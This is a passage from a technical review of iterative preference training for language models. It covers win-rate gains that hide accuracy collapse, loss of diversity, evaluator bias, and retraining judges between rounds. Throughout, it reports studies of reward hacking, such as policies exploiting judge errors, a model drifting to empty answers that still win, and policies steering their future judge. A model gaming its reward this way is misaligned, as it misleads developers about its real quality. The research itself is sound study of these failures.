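| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 16.6% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
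| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 16.9% | 17.3% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 12.7% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 18.5% | 15.9% | 18.4% |

Adding only rejected answers lowered three of the four scores. This fits Pan and colleagues' view that rejected answers matter less than chosen ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, also reports that adding DPO data by repeating prompts doesn't necessarily help.

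Comparing sets of answers worked better when the model wrote the answers itself. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.0% when trained to prefer the top two of five sampled answers per prompt over the bottom two. Gupta and colleagues compare this with 40.3% for DPO, taken from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper. But Meng and colleagues got 48.2% in another DPO run, which suggests that most of the lead may not come from the loss. Over three rounds with fresh prompts and an external reward model, the win rate rose from 44.6% to 49.0% and then 53.8%, with no sign yet of diminishing returns.

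The choice of rejected answers may matter more than their number. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers per prompt from the same Llama model, scored them with a reward model, and set the best against a small selection of the others. Rejecting the lowest-scoring answers, which were often near-duplicates, gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 50.8% and an Arena-Hard score of 35.3%. Grouping the candidates by meaning and rejecting the worst in each group gave 52.4% and 39.4%. The difference is within the noise on AlpacaEval but probably real on Arena-Hard. Training on a single best-and-worst pair with SimPO gave 47.6% and 34.6%, though SimPO also uses a different loss.

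The model did not grade its own answers in any of these experiments. Self-judging would add a risk, because one wrong choice of preferred answer spoils every comparison for that prompt. In the earlier boiling-water example, best-against-worst pairing produced one wrong pair, which preferred the polished mistake B to C. Comparing B with all the other answers also teaches the policy to prefer B to D and to A, the correct and complete answer. If the policy already favours A, the softmax gives A the largest downward push of the three rejected answers.

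## When win rates rise and other abilities fall

Most of the experiments so far measure progress by win rate, which reflects only the differences the evaluator detects between two answers. A model can win more comparisons while getting worse at abilities the comparisons don't test.

### High win rates and collapsed runs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, checked whether other abilities fell as win rates rose by running seven standard benchmarks of science, reading and common sense alongside preference training. They used online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them as they come, while the reference model stays fixed. The four models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the training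 judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so it is a proxy score by definition.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of three runs with different random seeds, on prompts that test harmlessness.

| Judge | Model | Win rate | Change in benchmark accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (weak) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.33 ± 1.50 |
| DeBERTa (weak) | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% ± 38.7 | −11.54 ± 16.03 |
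| DeBERTa (weak) | Gemma-2B | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.35 ± 14.08 |
| Skywork (strong) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | +1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Skywork (strong) | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% ± 2.8 | +0.20 ± 0.12 |
| Skywork (strong) | Gemma-2B | 73.6% ± 2.9 | +0.30 ± 0.56 |

Oh and colleagues report that models trained against DeBERTa often had win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points of accuracy. These averages are a poor guide to any single run. Gemma-2B's figures could come from accuracy changes of roughly −4, −4 and −29 points, or 0, −9 and −28, and in both cases one collapsed run accounts for most of the average loss. Llama-3.2-3B's win rates must have been something like 96%, 96% and 29%, so at least one run did badly even with DeBERTa as the judge. The clearest example of high win rates alongside falling accuracy is Qwen3-1.7B, which won nearly every comparison in all three runs but lost about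 5 points of accuracy.

When asked what naphthalene does, a collapsed Llama model trained against DeBERTa replied that an election hadn't been rigged. Gemma-2B, trained against a safety reward model called Beaver, gradually stopped answering. Its answers averaged 206 characters at the start, 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, perhaps because an empty answer is harmless.

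Training against the stronger judge did much less damage on these prompts, but the pattern reversed on general instructions from UltraFeedback. There, training against Skywork lowered the same three models' accuracy by 9.4 to 10.4 points on average, with standard deviations of 16 to 18, while training against DeBERTa raised it by about a point. The Skywork figures are consistent with one run in three losing about 30 points and the other two losing almost nothing. Gemma-2B's win rate stayed near 53% in every run, including whichever one collapsed, so the collapse could not be detected from the win rate.

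With GPT-5 judges, accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed within about 0.3 points of its starting value. But those runs also used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so the judge may not be the reason. Oh and colleagues also tried choosing prompts and pairs by the model's uncertainty instead of at random. This prevented Gemma-2B's collapse on the harmlessness prompts but not on UltraFeedback with Skywork, and each cycle took 20 times as long.

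### More correct answers, less variety

Narrower side effects can occur even without a bad judge. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) labelled answers by comparing them with known solutions, so the labels contained few errors. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets: CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice general knowledge), GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and MBPP (short Python programs). The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on the datasets' own solutions. Four more rounds used the model's own answers, either for fine-tuning on the correct ones, for DPO with correct answers preferred over incorrect ones, or for alternating between the two methods.

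Accuracy rose under all three methods. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the first round and later peaked at 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with the alternating recipe. On MATH and MBPP, DPO added between 0.4 and 4.6 points, depending on the model. Accuracy tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

To measure variety, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from each successive Mistral model. They counted distinct word sequences, used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning, and counted distinct equations on GSM8K. All three measures fell over the rounds for both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning.

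Wu and colleagues also looked at problems that the first-round model had missed but a later model solved. Given up to 64 attempts, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly helped the model select answers it could already produce. The test is weak evidence for CommonsenseQA, because each question has five options and blind guessing would almost always succeed within 64 attempts. It is more convincing for mathematics and code.

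The evidence on unfamiliar problems is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. After training on GSM8K, the Mistral models were tested on the algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Overall accuracy fell with fine-tuning and with the alternating recipe but rose with DPO. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO's improvement came at the expense of harder problems. They cite a growing gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. This relative gap can grow even when accuracy on hard problems improves. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on the easiest level and from 20% to 22% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.67 to 0.69. When Llama 2 70B was trained with the alternating recipe, variety fell again, but accuracy on the MATH problems rose.

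### What later studies found about variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, confirmed the loss of variety but traced much of it to an earlier stage. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they measured how much 16 answers differed in meaning. In the version that reasons before answering, ordinary fine-tuning on text from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. DPO then removed only another 4 points, because there was less left to remove. In the version trained on broader data, fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

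Some of that loss of diversity comes from the removal of wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. 83% of the drop remained on instructions with checkable format rules, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the two coding benchmarks.

Repeated preference training can quickly reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a system for absorbing new knowledge from text, trained for four rounds with IPO, a relative of DPO. In one run, accuracy rose from about 34% to 36.5% while the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 64 to 5. In a second run, accuracy rose from 35% to 39.1% while distinct outputs fell from 85 to 33. But accuracy can also fall while outputs remain varied. In another run, it dropped from 35.1% to 6.7% in a single round, with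 99 of every 100 outputs still distinct.

Training a model on its own answers does not always reduce variety. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy and lowered all three of their diversity measures. Fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct answers raised diversity and slightly lowered accuracy. Part of the difference in diversity is due to less accurate models giving more kinds of wrong answer, but even among correct solutions, the reinforcement-learning model's wording was about 15% less varied.

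Their main point concerns pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, which researchers often use to check whether training has narrowed a model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This depends only on *p*. A model that can solve a problem in only one way gets the same result as an equally accurate model that can solve it in ten. In the experiment, the two methods' scores with 8 and 32 attempts were statistically indistinguishable.

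### How training damages what the judge doesn't test

The DPO loss contains nothing about arithmetic unless the training prompts involve it. But the same parameters serve every task, so an update that makes chat answers more appealing can also change how the model does sums. Suppose a model's score *A* on some benchmark is near a local peak when preference training starts. If training changes the parameters by a small amount δ, the score changes by about

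$$\Delta A \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where *H* describes how steeply the score falls in each direction. Training twice as far in the same direction then costs four times as much. A short run may do no visible harm while a longer one ruins the model, though the approximation stops working before a complete collapse.

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on general instructions with eight methods, including DPO and several of its relatives. The model initially scored 6.45 out of 10 on the mathematics questions in MT-Bench. All eight methods lowered that score, and DPO lowered it to 4.70 while raising the writing score from 7.90 to 8.15. MT-Bench has only about ten mathematics questions, but the average score over four runs fell for every method.

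Narrowing has a simpler cause. Each round compounds the judge's preferences, so even a slight preference can nearly eliminate a good answer. Suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, and the judge prefers one of them 52.5% of the time. That is a reward gap of 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.1, each exact round multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by *e*, so after four rounds it is about 55 times as likely as the other.

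A win rate can't measure a loss of diversity, because the evaluator sees only one answer from each model at a time. In the Olmo 3 tests, both fully trained versions beat the base model in more than 97% of story-writing comparisons, but their stories were 63% less diverse. A user who asked for several stories would get much the same one each time.

A model can lose ability even when its training text stays varied. *No Model Required* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a model on generated text, with a filter that kept the text varied. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, still fell from 72.9% to about 65% over six generations, as it did without the filter. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K did not decline significantly. The experiment didn't use preference training, but it is a reason not to treat diversity as a measure of general ability.

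### Evaluators that share the judge's tastes

If the evaluator shares the training judge's biases, learning those biases will raise a model's win rate. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to select training data, then checked how well each trained model fitted Qwen's labels on 129 held-out prompts. By this measure, a model trained with SimPO beat the starting model on 87.6% of prompts. But on MT-Bench, which GPT-4o grades, the same model scored 7.23, below the starting model's 7.41. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the 87.6% figure only as a diagnostic.

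Evaluators can also favour models related to them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those models judge the copies. Their leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own "student", the copy trained on its answers, with the average of the rates that it and another judge give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that average. The published score averages this excess over both judges.

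For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the students had imitated the judges' answers and 5.2% when the judges had only chosen between pairs of answers for DPO. Near a 50% win rate, a score of 5.2% means that a related judge gives a student a win rate of about 53% where an unrelated judge gives 47%. That difference is small next to the gains in many of these studies, but large enough to affect close comparisons between methods. Li and colleagues trained only once on each judge's preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias accumulates over rounds. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, which may mean that they have similar preferences, so an evaluator from a different company isn't necessarily independent.

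Human judgements offer a partial check. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model trained on the output of GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to side wrongly with that model than to side wrongly against it. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. The effect on rankings was modest. On AlpacaEval 2, which a GPT-4 model judges, three models related to the judge ranked on average 1.3 places higher than in human voting.

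However, those models had learned by imitation. Fewer human evaluations exist for models trained on preferences over several rounds. The blind comparison that favoured Yuan and colleagues' later models was small, and the researchers judged the responses themselves.

### Why some models keep their abilities

Preference training can also leave other abilities intact or improve them. Besides the stable runs in the table, all the helpfulness runs with DeBERTa as judge raised average benchmark accuracy by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Geng and colleagues' DPO runs raised average scores on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, reasoning or coding.

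Judge strength matters, but the reversal between harmlessness and UltraFeedback prompts suggests that no single ranking of judges predicts the damage. Using DeBERTa as the judge caused damage on only one of the two kinds of prompt. The damage depends on how accurately the judge evaluates the policy's current answers, including degenerate ones such as an empty reply.

Training length matters even when the reward is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were automatically graded as right or wrong. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero. Penalising changes to the parameters did not prevent such collapses. A developer who tests only the final model would not know that performance had peaked earlier or when training should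 have stopped.

The starting model also matters, but its effect is less predictable. Oh and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more stable, which fits Gemma-2B's problems on the harmlessness prompts. But with Skywork on UltraFeedback, all three small models showed signs of a collapsed run. With only three runs per setting and a collapse in perhaps one of them, these experiments provide little evidence about which model is safest. They are stronger evidence that one successful run is not enough to call a recipe safe.

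### Judging several qualities separately

One remedy is to stop a gain in one quality from hiding losses in others. Umer and colleagues' multi-dimensional method does this by putting its three learned dimensions on the same scale before adding them. With equal weights, an answer that is 1 standard deviation above average on one dimension and 0.6 below on each of the other two scores −0.2 in total, so training discourages it. A single score that mostly tracked the first dimension would have rewarded it.

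Their controller tracks the share of the variation between answers that each dimension accounts for. If α_*l*(0) is dimension *l*'s share at the start and α_*l*(*t*) its share at step *t*, the drift is

$$D(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l(t)\,\log\frac{\alpha_l(t)}{\alpha_l(0)}$$

If three equal shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, the drift rises from 0 to 0.46. When the drift exceeds a set threshold, the controller gives the dominant dimension less weight and strengthens the KL penalty. After one pass through the data, the controller added only 0.6 points to the length-controlled win rate. The gain grew to 3.7 points by the third pass and 8.7 by the fifth, because runs without the controller had started to get worse.

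A judge with several dimensions helped only when the training update kept those dimensions separate. When Umer and colleagues combined the judge's verdicts into one number for SPPO, an iterative method related to DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 39.5%, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The full method also did better on MT-Bench, scoring 8.33 compared with 7.69 for reinforcement learning with a single score, with particularly large gains in coding. Language models did all the judging, so these results may reflect preferences that the evaluators share with the judge.

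### Requiring evaluators to agree

Yao and colleagues took a stricter approach and discarded any answer on which their evaluators didn't agree.

1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
2. Three copies of Qwen3-8B grade each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness.
3. A fourth copy looks for flaws and subtracts up to 0.15 from all three grades.
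4. An answer counts as good if every grade is at least 7 and bad if every grade is at most 4. The variance of the three grades must also be below 2.5.
5. The policy trains on the surviving answers with KTO, a method that uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

Training on the 1,871 answers kept from 54,236 raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 7.41 to 7.50. The same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it to 7.10, and those with the highest helpfulness grades lowered it to 7.18. Training on the kept answers also raised accuracy on IFEval, which checks by program whether answers follow instructions, from 52.7% to 57.3%. In comparisons judged by two other companies' models, GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers on 50% of held-out prompts and SimPO's on 27%, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave almost the same split.

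It is less clear which part of the filter is responsible for its effect. Removing the variance rule more than doubled the number of surviving answers, to 4,297, and lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.24. Yet three grades between 7 and 10 can't have a sample variance above 3 or a population variance above 2, so the rule should hardly ever reject an answer that has passed the thresholds. The published description of the filter may be incomplete.

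Agreement among copies of one model also offers limited protection, since they can all make the same mistake. Replacing the evaluator with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini changed more than a quarter of the selected answers but barely affected the results. The mathematics score still fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness grade penalises long derivations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.80 on MT-Bench after training with the method, slightly below its original 7.85. The study covers a single round with outside judges, so it doesn't test whether agreement would keep a self-judging loop stable.

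None of these judges rewards diversity across answers, so diversity needs a separate remedy. *DIVE* (2025) proposes a way of building training data that kept a model's answers more diverse than the plain loop did in every round, and the gap grew over the rounds. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, recover diversity after training by resetting selected layers to their values from before post-training. They report substantially more diverse output with little loss of quality in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

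## Whether retraining the judge between rounds solves the problem

Many of these failures occur because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the judge scores accurately. One remedy is to retrain the judge every round on new labels for the policy's latest answers. In small experiments, this removes most but not all of the over-optimisation. The result depends heavily on which labels the judge trains on and which version of the policy starts the next round.

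The new labels for retraining the judge generally have to come from outside the loop. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge.

### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf and colleagues studied this remedy with a policy of 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and their 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They ran four rounds, each with three steps:

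1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the better one.
2. A new judge of 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) trains on the labels, always starting from the same checkpoint.
3. The policy trains against this judge for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a very weak KL penalty.

They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

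In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round trained the judge on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from its original version, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at a given KL divergence. The gains flattened after about three rounds for most methods, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four.

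Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most because training pushes the policy towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first. Different distributions show that the judges disagree, but identical distributions would not show that they agree, because the judges could still rank the answers in opposite orders.

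More rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to reach the goal of a stable judge, one that stays the same when developers optimise a policy against it and then retrain the judge on the results. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a judge if, among other conditions, a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because slightly different scores can lead the policy to very different answers.

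*Cooper* (2025) updated the reward model continually during reinforcement learning instead of between rounds. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems dropped from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. Continual updates prevented this collapse, but accuracy ended at 58.05%, barely higher than it had been with the fixed model before the drop.

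### Pooling labels, combining judges and restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the judge's training data. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest 1,000 labels or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds did worse. By round 4 the pooled set had 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as the others, so the amount of data probably mattered more than the mix. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, although the two set-ups differ. With pooling, however, training the judge takes longer every round.

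Combining the judges from successive rounds would avoid that drawback. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the judges' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the judges' parameters. With 70-million-parameter judges, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest judge alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both improved substantially, and by round 4 they performed nearly as well as pooling the labels.

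The choice of starting policy made the largest difference, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy every round was the most robust option. With the same method of sampling labels, runs that restarted improved every round, while runs that continued from the latest policy over-optimised again in round 2 and had mean gold scores no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4.

The exact solution of the penalised objective shows what restarting changes. If the judge in round *k* gives scores *r_k*, the policy after *T* rounds is

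$$\pi_T^{\text{restart}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_T/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi_T^{\text{continue}} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T)/\beta}$$

Restarting from the original model each round discards the earlier judges' mistakes. Continuing from the previous round's model adds up all the judges' scores, so a mistake in round 1 still affects the model until later judges outweigh it.

In theory, the policy can recover quickly. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, 10% of answers are flawed after three rounds with the flawed judge, and one round with a perfect judge would cut that to less than 2%. But real training can reinforce only answers the policy samples. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change much.

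A compromise that averaged the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies improved steadily over the rounds, but it didn't help the seeds that had over-optimised badly to recover, or match the results of restarting.

Restarting also limits the policy to how far one round of training can move it. Iterated DPO normally continues from the latest policy, which was the least robust option of those compared. The comparison may be too pessimistic for DPO, though, because Wolf and colleagues' KL penalty was so weak that one round could do a great deal of damage.

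### How the policy affects its next judge

The policy writes the answers on which the judge retrains, so it influences the scores it will get later. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the judge responds by fitting the new labels. To get the highest score after the judge has responded, the policy would have to maximise

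$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + g \cdot I(x,y)$$

Here *r* is the judge's score. The influence *I* is how the judge's parameters would change if answer *y* had slightly more weight in the retraining data. The vector *g* is the direction in parameter space that most increases the average score of the policy's answers. The product of *I* and *g* is the steering term, which measures whether retraining on *y* would raise or lower the policy's later scores.

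Ordinary training leaves out the steering term. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 1 but the judge gives it 3. Ordinary training pushes the policy towards this answer because of its inflated score. But accurate labels will lower that score at the next retraining. A simplified steering term that includes only the answer's effect on its own score is therefore negative and proportional to 1 − 3 = −2. For an underrated answer, the term is positive.

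According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving the term out causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the judge's errors and retraining then reinforces them. It is puzzling that retraining would reinforce the errors, since accurate labels on overrated answers should correct them. Their appendix gives a more plausible account, in which retraining corrects one error, but by then the policy has shifted to answers where the judge is wrong in a new way. This keeps happening if the judge is too simple to represent true quality, because correcting its scores for one kind of answer makes them less accurate for another.

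The full steering term isn't necessarily a safeguard either, because it also favours answers that would make the retrained judge give higher scores to everything the policy writes, regardless of quality. The simplified version avoids this incentive because it handles one answer at a time.

Gauthier and colleagues tested how the judge's capacity affects training in a toy problem. The answers were points in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality had a single narrow peak. The judge was a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent answers. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. Widening the layers to 256 units largely solved this. Training the judge on every past answer also let the policy approach the peak, but increasing the number of recent answers from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help.

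The derivation assumes that the judge's training loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single minimum. The small network's loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 points Gauthier and colleagues checked. A cruder correction that skips the most computationally demanding part of the calculation still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one, so the method may work even when the assumption fails.

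### A correction that anticipates retraining

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximate steering term to the judge's score. Calculating the term directly requires knowing the answer's true quality. A version that needs less computation instead uses the change in the judge's scores after the latest retraining. It rests on the assumption that if an answer's score fell, the old score was too high and the new one may be too.

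Suppose answer P scores 2.0, down from 2.6 before retraining, and answer Q scores 1.8, up from 1.7. Ordinary selection picks P. Adding the change in score, with a weight of 1, gives 1.4 for P and 1.9 for Q, so the method picks Q. When the labels are comparisons, the method uses the change in the gap between two answers' scores in the same way.

Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds, each with a single prompt:

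1. The policy writes eight short answers, and the method selects the one with the highest score, with or without the correction.
2. A frozen copy of the original Llama compares the selected answer with one of its own. It prefers whichever answer it finds more probable per token.
3. The judge trains on this comparison, and the policy trains to imitate the selected answer.

Only the judge's final layer was trainable, so it was the kind of limited judge for which the theory predicts problems. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true labels beat ordinary retraining 63.2% of the time, and the version that needs fewer resources beat it 54.6%.

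The first result isn't a fair comparison, because that version used the frozen Llama's preferences to select answers and ordinary retraining did not. The second is weak evidence. It rests on one training run, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The one-sided test that Gauthier and colleagues used gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. All the comparisons are between trained policies, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made Llama worse than it was before training. The less resource-intensive estimate did work as intended, correctly identifying whether the judge was overrating or underrating an answer about 93% of the time.

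### Why both results can be right

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining makes the judge more reliable, while Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can fail, but the two groups tested different training loops. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all the labels and restarting the policy. Gauthier and colleagues' main toy experiment used only recent answers and kept training the same policy. Most of the collapse disappeared when they kept all the data or enlarged the judge. Wolf and colleagues' own runs did badly when they continued from an over-optimised policy.

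The two also agree about the judge's size. Wolf and colleagues' judges were far smaller than the gold model they had to imitate. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, and the larger judge did better. A large judge with pooled labels remains untested over many rounds. Four rounds may be too few for slow problems to appear, and the toy experiment's thousands of rounds are far more than any developer would run with human labels.

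### Loops that settle, oscillate or narrow

Even a judge that always matched human preferences exactly would leave one problem unsolved. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assume such a judge and ask where repeated training leads. They mainly analyse IPO, in which an answer's reward is its probability of beating a sampled opponent. With β as the strength of the penalty, the update is

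$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

Here *w_t*(*y*) is the probability that answer *y* beats its opponent. A fraction λ of opponents come from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The parameter α sets how closely the reference model follows the policy, from α = 0, where the reference is always the original model, to α = 1, where it is always the latest one.

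The loop converges to a single policy from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda\,\|A\|}{2\beta} < 1$$

where *A* is the table of win probabilities between answers, minus one half, and ‖*A*‖ is the most by which it can stretch a vector. A reference that stays close to the original model, a strong penalty, and opponents from a fixed source all make convergence easier.

If the condition fails, what happens depends on the preferences. People's preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, when different comparisons turn on different qualities. Suppose that each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + *a*. Near the point where all three are equally likely, the policy oscillates without settling if

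$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

This always holds when α = 1, provided some opponents come from the current policy. It holds even if the reference never changes when *a* = 0.3, β = 0.1 and every opponent comes from the current policy. Taking half the opponents from a fixed source makes the loop locally stable for any α below 0.5.

When the preferences rank the answers consistently, the policy narrows instead. With α = 1, it ends up always giving the top-ranked answer. A smaller α limits the narrowing but doesn't prevent it. If each answer's reward were fixed, the exponents from successive rounds would add up to at most 1/(1 − α) times the exponent from one round, so α = 0.9 would eventually concentrate the policy as much as ten rounds of ordinary continuation.

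Ordinary self-judging corresponds to α = 1 and λ = 1. In this model it would settle only by losing all variety, although real training usually stops after a few rounds.

Chen and colleagues checked these patterns by applying the update 3,000 times to sets of four answers with human ratings. They did not use a language model. Increasing α or λ/β produced larger oscillations when preferences were cyclic and more narrowing when they were consistent. Of the sets they kept, 118 had cycles and 4,924 had consistent rankings. Because they based each comparison on one quality chosen at random, these counts are weak evidence of how common cycles are in practice. Their analysis of DPO gives the same qualitative results.

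### Merging the models from successive rounds

A developer can also keep the reference model closer to the original by averaging models from different rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) takes a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far and uses the result as the next round's reference. It learns the averaging weights from preference pairs, with an extra term that discourages putting all the weight on one model.

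They ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B, with a fixed 13-billion-parameter reward model labelling the policy's new answers. They then flipped 10% of the labels at random. The table shows win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the evaluator.

| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest model | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
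| Weighted average | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

The ordinary loop's 1.8-point drop in round 3 could be noise, because the test used 1,000 prompts. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell by more, from 28.7% to 23.4%, while weighted averaging reached 38.8%.

Unstable training on noisy labels explains the decline better than over-optimisation, which is how Fu and Xue describe it. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the round 3 answers lower, at 0.589 compared with 0.621 in round 2. If the policy had been exploiting that model's errors, the score should have risen. Without flipped labels, the ordinary loop improved every round and reached 63.9%.

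Merging helped there too, reaching 70.8%, so it does more than protect against noise. But it can't make up for uninformative labels. With half the labels flipped, the ordinary loop ended at 49.0% and the merged loop at 50.1%.

### What Meta reports from repeated rounds

Meta pooled labels in its six rounds for Llama 3 in 2024, as Wolf and colleagues would later recommend. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also made some of the labelling harder as the model improved. For tool use, annotators began with single-turn requests and ended with tasks that needed several steps.

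*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) follows the process for much longer, covering 15 successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. In each cycle, annotators compared answers from recent conversations, and Meta retrained its reward models on all the labels collected so far. It then trained a new chat model, starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The reference model in the reinforcement-learning stage was a moving average of earlier checkpoints, much like the merged references that Fu and Xue tested.

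The report shows how quickly a judge goes out of date. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on each new batch of labels, before and after retraining on that batch. In the "fixed" conversations, annotators judged the last reply in an existing chat, and in the "live" ones they chatted with the model themselves.

| New batch | Fixed, before | Fixed, after | Live, before | Live, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
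| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On live conversations, a reward model only a month or two old was barely better than chance. Changes in users' prompts, as well as in the chat model, may account for part of this. Retraining restored the reward model's accuracy without reducing it on older batches, which supports keeping the old labels.

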